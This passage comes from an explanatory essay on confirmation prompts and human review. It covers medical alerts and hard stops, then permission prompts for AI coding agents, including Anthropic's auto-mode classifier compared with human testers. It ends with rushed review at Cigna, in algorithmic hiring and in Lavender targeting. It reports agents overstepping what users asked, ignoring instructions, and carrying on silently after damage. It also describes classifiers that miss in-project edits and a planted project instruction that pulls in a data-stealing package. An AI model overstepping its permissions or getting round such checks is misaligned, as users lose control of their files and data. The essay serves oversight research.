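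Users took fewer unjustified risks with the changing questions than with ordinary boxes, and fewer still when they expected an audit. Neither version detectably changed how often they accepted justified risks. This matters because a box that simply frightened people would also have stopped them from opening attachments they needed.

Changing the form makes it harder to answer without looking, but people can still look and then lie to get on with their work. The audit gives them a reason to answer truthfully. Similarly, participants in a study Cummings describes made fewer errors when they had to justify themselves. The audit works only as long as someone reads the answers. If the housing office announces an audit and nobody ever hears from the auditor, the clerk will eventually ignore the audit too.

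Changing the box can also cause errors, because a clerk in a hurry may click the wrong button if "Pay" and "Cancel" swap places. Varying what she has to look up and leaving the buttons where they are is safer. Even then, variety can only get her to read the box. A different colour, for example, would not have made the trader's last box more informative.

### Photographs that interrupt nobody

A hospital can also show doctors who the patient is without asking them anything. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) studied an emergency department in Boston that displayed patients' photographs at the top of their records. The study covered 2,558,746 orders, 23% of them for patients with a photograph.

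Doctors made 28% fewer wrong-patient errors with a photograph of the patient than without one (133 per 100,000 orders, compared with 186). After the researchers adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients were, the odds of an error were 43% lower with a photograph. The photographs took none of the doctors' time, and the cameras and accessories cost the department less than US$1,600.

The study was not randomised, and its figures suggest that some of the difference between the two groups of orders may have had causes other than the photographs. During the hospital's campaign to take more photographs, the share of orders with one rose by 2.2 percentage points a month. If each photograph lowered the error rate by 53 per 100,000 orders, the department's overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 a month, but the reported fall was 0.19.

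Such causes can mislead. In the Boston data, doctors made slightly more errors when they had more windows open. But Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, cite a randomised trial in which limiting the number of open records did not reduce errors.

Rzewnicki and colleagues examined 3.4 million ordering sessions at three children's hospitals and found that the odds of an error were 40% lower when the record had a photograph. The overall error rate also fell by 24% after all three hospitals adopted the programme, though other changes may have contributed.

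However, Black and Hispanic children were less likely to have a photograph, and the hospitals did not photograph babies under six months, who are especially easy to confuse. A hospital that relies on photographs still needs another safeguard for patients without them.

The housing office can apply the same idea by showing the tenant's name and a photograph of the building at the top of every file. If the clerk has two files open, she may then notice that she is in the wrong one before she prepares a payment, without a confirmation box interrupting her.

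### When a barrier works too well

A hard stop doesn't depend on attention, so it can succeed where a warning fails. But it also stops people who are right.

Penn Medicine describes a trial led by Brian Strom in which nearly 2,000 clinicians prescribed warfarin, which prevents blood clots, or a common antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. If a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, a nearly hard stop blocked the order until the clinician took extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy. The control group kept the hospitals' existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened.

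Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the alerts in the intervention group, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because the barrier had delayed treatment with the antibiotic for two patients and with warfarin for two others.

There were 194 alerts in the intervention group, so the barrier led clinicians to give up about 85 more orders than the usual procedure would have. One treatment was delayed for every 21 additional orders given up. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have been harmed, which the trial did not establish. Bell and colleagues do not consider the delays to have harmed the patients, but the ethics board could not assume that the next delay would also be harmless.

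The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes, even if the clinician had given up on a drug that the patient urgently needed. A test of a barrier needs to count the good actions it prevents as well as the bad ones.

Requiring an answer without such a barrier may achieve little. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that clinicians had to answer with an ordinary one that they could ignore. Both warned against combining warfarin with certain painkillers. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

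In an interview for HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Citigroup's limit also meets this standard, since a desk that wants to sell US$58 million has no need to sell US$444 billion. The drug combination in Strom's first trial meets it less well, because some patients need both drugs. In such cases, a hard stop needs a quick override, such as a call to a pharmacist who answers within minutes.

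### Undo, delay or a second person

Designers can sometimes do without a confirmation box. They can let people undo the action, delay its effect or require another person's approval.

An undo option takes no time from people whose actions are correct. It suits slips particularly well, because people often notice them just after acting. For all 5,246 orders in ECRI's figures, the person cancelled the order within ten minutes and then placed it for someone else.

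Undo cannot reverse effects that have already left the system. At 8:12, five minutes after the missile alert, the Hawaiian agency cancelled it. The cancellation stopped further transmission, but it did not remove the alert from phones that had already displayed it, and it included no notice that the alert was false. The agency had no correction ready and wrongly believed that it had to consult the federal emergency agency before issuing one. The official correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. When an action cannot be undone, the organisation should prepare a remedy in advance, which in this case would have been a message for false alerts.

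**Delayed execution** holds an action in the system for a while before it takes effect. Citigroup had such a delay, though its purpose was to get a better price. An algorithm divided the orders into small pieces and spread them over the day. When the trader cancelled, the firm had sold less than 1% of the US$189 billion that had reached the algorithm.

But delay is useful only if someone discovers the error in time. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The trader found the error by chance while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded a different trade correctly, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. Another monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

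A housing office could hold the first payment to a new bank account for two days and text the applicant about the change. The applicant knows whether she asked for it, while the clerk can only guess. The text has to go to the phone number on file before the change, since a fraudster may have replaced the number too. The delay would be a poor choice if the applicant's family faces eviction tomorrow.

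**A second approver** can catch a false belief that the first person cannot recognize as false. Another officer could have stopped the Hawaii alert this way. A second approver helps less if both people can be wrong for the same reason, as the Patriot crews at Karbala were.

Adding a second person can also make the first one less careful. Suppose one clerk catches 40% of wrong payments. If a second clerk catches 40% of the rest, together they stop 64%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and their catch rates fall to 20%, together they stop only 36%, less than the 40% one careful clerk would stop alone. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not detectably reduce errors, which gives some reason to worry about this.

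It helps to hide the first person's answer from the second. The second clerk could enter the amount from the applicant's award letter instead of clicking a button below "Approved by A. Meyer", and the software could compare the two entries. She also needs to be able to concentrate. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* reports interviews with 26 staff who prepared or double-checked high-risk drugs in an emergency department. Their answers suggest that an area free of distractions would make the second check easier, although interviews can't show how many errors it would prevent.

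Finally, a second person may be unavailable when the action is urgent. Oliveira recommended that the software require a supervisor's password for a missile alert. But on the day of the false alert, the supervisor of the incoming shift was not in the room. If the attack had been real, finding a supervisor might have delayed the warning. The agency's later rule requires two qualified officers, which is easier to meet because three were on duty.

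### A specimen confirmation

Suppose the office asks the clerk to confirm only payments that are unusually large or go to a new account. For one of these, the old and new boxes could look like this:

| Part | Old box | New box |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "This payment" | "Rent arrears for Maria Keller, 14 Mill Street, to her landlord" |
| Amount | Not shown | "€18,400" |
| What differs from normal | Not shown | "20 times the usual €920. The bank account changed two days ago, through the website." |
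| What cannot be undone | Not shown | "The money leaves at 4 pm today. After that, we can get it back only if the recipient agrees." |
| What the clerk has to do | Click "Yes" | "Enter the last four digits of the landlord's account number from the signed tenancy agreement (document 6)." |
| Buttons | "Yes" and "No" | "Pay €18,400" and "Hold payment" |

Comparing the amount with the usual payment can expose a typing error. Ms Keller is two months behind, so her arrears should be €1,840, but someone has typed an extra zero. The clerk might overlook the error if the request shows only "€18,400", but adding "20 times the usual €920" gives the clerk a reason to stop and check.

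Asking for the last four digits of the account number protects against paying the wrong account. The box doesn't show the digits, so the clerk has to look them up in the agreement. The software then compares her entry with the account it is about to pay. If a fraudster changed the account through the website, the digits don't match and the payment stops, even if she didn't think about why the office wanted them.

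The digits will also fail to match if the landlord really has changed banks. The clerk then needs a quick way to check, such as calling the landlord at the number in the signed agreement, or the office will repeat the delays of Strom's trial. She shouldn't call a number from the website form, because whoever entered the account number also entered that.

Entering the digits doesn't check the amount. A clerk who ignores the comparison can copy the correct account number and still pay ten times too much. The office could block payments of €10,000 or more, well above any normal arrears, until a colleague works out the amount separately and releases them. It should not ask the clerk to copy the amount from the box, because she could copy it correctly without noticing the extra zero.

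## Approving the actions of AI agents

The clerk's new payment box works because the office knows beforehand what a payment is and how one can go wrong. The office can't prepare in the same way for an AI agent, which chooses its own steps. Suppose the clerk asks an agent to remove duplicate documents from the March applications. Partway through, the agent asks to run `python3 clean.py`. She can't tell from this line whether the program will delete twelve copies of one payslip or the whole folder.

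This question is a *permission prompt*, a confirmation request about one particular step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises. The language model inside the agent only produces text, including requests to use a tool. A second program, the *harness*, receives each request and, depending on its rules, carries it out, refuses it or asks the user. It then passes the result back to the model, which makes its next request. One session can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

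### What a command hides

A harness can judge some requests precisely. For example, a request to edit a file with the harness's own editing tool specifies the file. But agents also type commands into a *shell*, which can run any program on the computer, and the harness can judge those commands only by their text.

The text of a command is a poor guide to what it will do. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a short Python script that deletes the same files. A routine build command may run a script that a stranger hid in one of the program's components, and that script may copy the user's login keys. Showing more of the command doesn't necessarily help. When Zhong and colleagues told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, the approval prompt displayed a script with its own error handling. The prompt also included an option not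 to ask again about that kind of edit.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Actual harm occurred in 158 of them, and the rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the confirmation prompt did not show what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems.

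When review failed, it was usually because nobody saw a prompt. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the prompts too, since people turn them off to avoid answering hundreds per session. The reports can't show how often review fails, because users who stop a bad command have little reason to write about it. They do show that users can't rely on the agent to tell them when something has gone wrong. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

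### Customer and overseer

The user of an agent has to pursue a goal with it and also judge whether each of its steps is safe, which Mitchell and colleagues see as a basic difficulty of overseeing agents. Every careful look at a prompt delays the result the user is waiting for, whereas a pharmacist who blocks a prescription isn't the one waiting for the drug.

Even programmers, who can understand an agent's commands, often don't read them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

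Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% said they often did so for some actions, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of such problems. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained it if heavy users both hear about more problems and review less closely. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing rushed, duplicate and suspicious ones.

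Supervision is also tiring in itself. Agents reduced the workload of 83% of the developers, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### Anthropic's experiment

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. At first it required the user's approval for every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In *auto mode*, a second AI model, the *classifier*, makes most of these decisions instead of the user.

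Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. Other actions go to the classifier unless a rule already covers them. The classifier first makes a quick pass that flags anything doubtful, then reasons at more length about what it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

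In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of this classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

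The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers and the classifier had both judged every command and either could stop it, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely above the classifier's 89.0% alone. The testers would have added about as little to the classifier as Skitka's students added to their monitoring aid.

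The classifier's catch rate stayed the same throughout a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers' two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click in the first place. Fatigue also can't explain all the misses, since testers who had seen few prompts still missed five in six.

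In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove people are careless. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of these rejections are probably requests for a different approach, because the "no" option invites the user to say what to change. Even so, the rejections suggest people read the plans and have opinions about them.

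By June 2026, users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Without a classifier, those sessions would have had no check on the agent's actions.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations under American health privacy rules. It also warns users not to treat the mode as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

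### How far the result carries

The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore weak evidence about an engineer who is about to change a live customer database.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let the agent work longer without interruption. Its figures from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, perhaps according to the kind of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

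The headline comparison also leaves out how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, even though a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In the same round of tests, it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That sample is too small for a precise rate, but these cases resemble everyday problems more closely than a planted command does.

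Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, ten of them dangerous. If the classifier catches 89% of the dangerous steps and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, it stops about nine dangerous steps and 40 harmless ones, so about four in five blocks are mistakes. After most of these mistakes, the agent simply retries and the user is unaffected. A person who reviewed only the blocked steps would find a dangerous one among every five or six, compared with one in 1,000 if they reviewed every step. These figures are rough because the classifier's two rates come from different tests.

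People did far better in an independent experiment with simpler prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unnecessary actions.

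That is more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and the prompts probably explain much of the difference. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, data or recipient involved. "Read private messages" is easier to judge than a line of shell code. There were also only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned something the user had not asked for.

In Yan's second group, participants reviewed only the exceptions. A model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent them the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no more than people who had judged all 18 actions, although they spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight. The session was too short to cause much fatigue, so the sorting might help more over a working day.

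The classifier has weaknesses too. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a benchmark in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code ambiguous requests in 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old branches of a project or cancelling a job. Of the 253 actions that followed, 93 made changes by editing files inside the project. Such edits skip the classifier, and the benchmark counted them as misses. The researchers used an older model than the one that does the checking now, but most edits inside the project still go through unchecked.

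In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps isn't safe. He points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a package that steals data. The command looks ordinary, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

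### Step, plan, batch or boundary

The clerk with the duplicate documents could approve something other than single commands. Each option shows her a different part of the work.

| What she approves | What she might see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A single step | "Run `python3 clean.py`" | What the program does, and how the step fits with the others |
| The whole plan | "Find documents of the same type, keep the newest, delete the rest" | Whether the agent keeps to the plan |
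| The finished batch, before it takes effect | "212 files deleted, 1 file changed outside the March folder" | Why the agent made each change |
| A boundary for all such tasks | "May change the March folder. May not send anything." | What happens inside the boundary |

A user who can't judge a shell command can still judge a plan that concerns things she knows. If the agent plans to keep only the newest copy of each document, for example, she may object because she remembers that the older copy of a tenancy agreement is often the signed one. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had requested, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

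Approving a plan has the weakness that Olson and Sarter found among pilots, who were worse at noticing problems in how the automation carried out an instruction. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. The interface can make this worse. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan usually also switches the session to auto mode, so one answer settles both the plan and how closely anyone will check the steps. Shift+Tab normally changes the permission mode, but Anthropic's documentation warns that it approves the plan when the approval question is open, so a user trying to choose a stricter mode could start the work by accident.

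With batch review, the agent works first and the person checks the result before it becomes final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. They tried it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. On its own, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks. With the new file system, Claude Code saw a list of changed files after each command and reversed the damage itself in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, for example when a script deleted the source files after copying them elsewhere.

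The user could still have rejected those three batches, but the experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed. A long list of plausible changes is hard to read. In Wu's survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. The clerk's list should therefore start with deletions and anything outside the March folder, and end with the 200 identical payslips.

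Batch review, like an undo option, can't help once an agent has read a password or sent an email, so Zhong's file system still requests approval before an agent reads files in sensitive places. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a related approach to commands, in which a harness rolls back a blocked command and gives the agent the reason.

A boundary enforced by software protects the clerk even when she isn't looking. A boundary written only in the agent's instructions is weaker. Among Zhong's 290 reports, agents had ignored an instruction in 38, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session. According to Anthropic's documentation, a limit that a user states in conversation can be lost in the same way, and Anthropic recommends a fixed rule when the limit must be guaranteed.

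Rules can fail because they are too broad. Participants in Yan's third group set one rule each for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they saw, and the group blocked only about 40% of all excessive actions, the lowest share of the three groups. Yan assigned some of its members later and not at random, which weakens the comparison. "Ask" was still a sensible choice, because the spending rule covered both the airport ride that the task required and a lounge pass that nobody wanted, and "never" would have blocked both. Narrower rules, such as a rule about one folder, are easier to get right.

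Some software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also paid less attention when the agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer. It is reasonable to worry less about harm outside the sandbox, but an agent can still delete everything inside it.

None of these units shows harm that builds up over several steps, unless the interface connects them. Reading an applicant's file and sending an email may each be fine, but together they can leak the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a prompt that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and states their combined consequence.

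### What other vendors ask about

Vendors disagree about which actions an agent should need approval for. The table shows how six coding agents treated changes made with their own file tools. Zhong and colleagues examined the agents before Anthropic changed its default.

| Agent | File inside the project | File elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
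| Codex (OpenAI) | Allows | Refuses | On, but can rerun a command outside it |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can rerun a command outside it |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Copilot in VS Code (Microsoft) | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

An agent's design affects how often users have to answer approval requests. On 112 simple file tasks, Codex asked the user an average of 0.4 times per task, Claude Code 0.9 times and Gemini 2.2 times. Codex asks less often because it first tries a command in a sandbox. Only if that fails does it ask the user whether to run the same opaque command without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind lead people to turn the sandbox off.

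Automated review is spreading beyond Anthropic. Codex has an "Auto-review" mode, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had built his own version before auto mode existed. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, his version used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and send sensitive ones to a person through the company's chat.

Outside coding, designers have tried other ways to involve users. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's tools for building agents can hand a step back to a person, who can accept it, refuse it or correct its details.

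### Who should do the routine checking

Anthropic's approach gives routine checks to a machine and leaves people to review the plan and occasional exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues instead argue that agents should be built around what the person overseeing them needs to judge well, and that these needs deserve the same priority as the agent's abilities.

Besides the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, they warn of a danger that did not exist in her control rooms. Companies may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward agents for those qualities, and the next reviewers will find it harder to object.

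Some of the proposed remedies change the interface. The agent could stop at consequential steps and offer alternatives, or finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together. The organisation could also schedule breaks, have people regularly do the task without the agent, and separate the person who approves the work from the person who benefits from it. This separation removes the conflict between the roles of customer and overseer, but it requires a second person's time.

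One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but say that tools can't prevent fatigue in a long session and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. A third objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

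A supporter of the classifier can make a strong case that hundreds of commands per session leave no time for reflection, and that a person who catches 5% of the dangerous ones isn't exercising much skill that automation could erode. Mitchell's paper supports its remedies with earlier research and doesn't test them together on agents, whereas the classifier's catch rate has been measured.

Those who agree with Mitchell can answer that Anthropic compared its classifier with a badly designed human check. Yan's participants show that people can do much better when prompts are few and plain. A user who hears from the agent only after repeated blocks will also know little about what it has been doing, like Bainbridge's operator at the moment of takeover.

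The two sides are closer than this suggests. Mitchell and colleagues want machines to verify whatever needs no judgement, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review where the stakes are high. They disagree about whether a better human check could come near the classifier's catch rate without placing more of a burden on users than they would accept. For single shell commands, the evidence favours the classifier. Even the 60% in Yan's experiment came from 18 easy prompts, and under the expected-cost rule most commands are too harmless to justify a minute of a person's time.

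The classifier is weakest at judging what the user has agreed to, which the user knows best. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user wrote "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user could have settled the question in a few seconds if the agent had asked about the consequence rather than the command.

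The housing office could confine the agent to a copy of the March folder, have the clerk read the agent's plan, and use a classifier to check the steps. If a step is dangerous and the clerk's instructions don't clearly cover it, she gets a question she can answer: "You asked the agent to remove duplicates. This step would also delete 14 signed agreements that have no other copy. Delete them or keep them?"

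## Giving reviewers the time, information and authority to refuse

The clerk can answer the agent's question about the 14 agreements properly only if she has time to open a few of them and won't get into trouble for the delay. This depends on her employer, who decides how many cases she gets, what she may look at and what happens when she refuses. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats organisations as a source of automation bias alongside users and technical design.

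### How many minutes each case gets

An employer can test a workload with a short calculation:

*minutes available per case = (paid minutes − minutes for other work) ÷ number of cases*

The earlier figure of 24 files a day was based on the clerk reading files for all eight hours. If breaks, phone calls and meetings take two hours, she has 360 minutes left. At 20 minutes a file, she can read 18. If she gets 60 files, she has six minutes for each.

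A reviewer with 60 files could read 18 properly and sign the other 42 without a proper reading. If she picks the 18 at random, and a proper reading catches 60% of wrong refusals, she stops 18% of all wrong refusals. Better training might raise the 60%, but even if she caught every wrong refusal in the files she read, she would stop only 30% of the total. She could instead skim all 60 for six minutes each, but then she could catch only the errors that show up in that time.

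The twenty minutes should come from timing careful staff who have no target to meet. It is only an average, and a disputed tenancy might take an hour. A clerk with a daily limit can make up that time on easier files, but a clerk with an hourly target has to cut the reading short.

### Job applicants with low scores

Reviewers who are short of time may cut some reviews more than others. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. Most of these employers thought the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose by hand who went through. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when many people applied. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers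 were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

In the ICO's case study, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager starts with the green applicants, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person confirms them.

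A check like this can catch the software's mistake only when it overrates someone. The manager can notice the mistake while reading that person's answers, but nobody reads the answers of people the software underrates, so the employer never learns about those mistakes.

The manager may be behaving sensibly. Suppose 200 people apply for one job and the manager has five hours. Reading 20 green applications for 15 minutes each is probably a better way to find one good employee than reading all 200 for 90 seconds each. More time might not help the red applicants, because the manager could spend it on the green ones. An employer who wants a check on rejections therefore has to make it a separate task, for example by asking a colleague to read the red applications without seeing the colours.

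The alternative is to admit that rejections are automated. The ICO lets employers choose between meaningful human involvement for every applicant and automated decisions with the required legal safeguards. It cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO doesn't count setting up the scoring as human involvement, because that work is done long before anyone applies.

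The ICO does not estimate how many rejections nobody read, so its findings show that the problem exists but not how large it is.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, describes a review process at the American health insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If they don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who signs the denial.

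According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but the number of claims also limits how long the reviews can have been. An internal scorecard shows one doctor denying 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. If she had spent eight hours every weekday only on these claims, she would have had just under ten seconds for each. Giving each claim five minutes would have taken about 31 doctors working the same hours. This calculation relies on the scorecard, and Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about its numbers.

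The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* says the reporting contains factual errors and describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

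That description doesn't mention the patient's medical records. If it is complete, the doctor sees little that the software hasn't already used. She can confirm that the codes don't match, but she can't find out whether this patient needed the test, and more time would hardly help.

Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

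Cigna says its doctors would overturn a denial on appeal if they saw information establishing that the test was necessary. But Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so for the other 95% that information would never reach a reviewer.

The doctors also had a reason to be quick, because each month they received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, and that PxDx only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right that the policy settles these cases, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could have told patients that software applied a rule. But a doctor needs the medical record to decide any case that depends on the individual patient.

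No court has yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links the surviving claims to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed.

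Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

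### Lavender and Minab

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that it used AI to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, as many as 37,000 at one point. They said the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and Abraham wrote that this was mainly to make sure the person was a man.

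The officers also said that a sample check had found about 10% of the identifications to be wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would have caught such a mistake only where the software had marked a woman.

The Israeli army denies this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the criteria in international law and the army's own rules. The 20-second figure rests on anonymous testimony, and the army's account of what analysts must do doesn't establish how long they actually took.

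A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so these causes remain allegations. Palantir, which makes the AI-enabled targeting system Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

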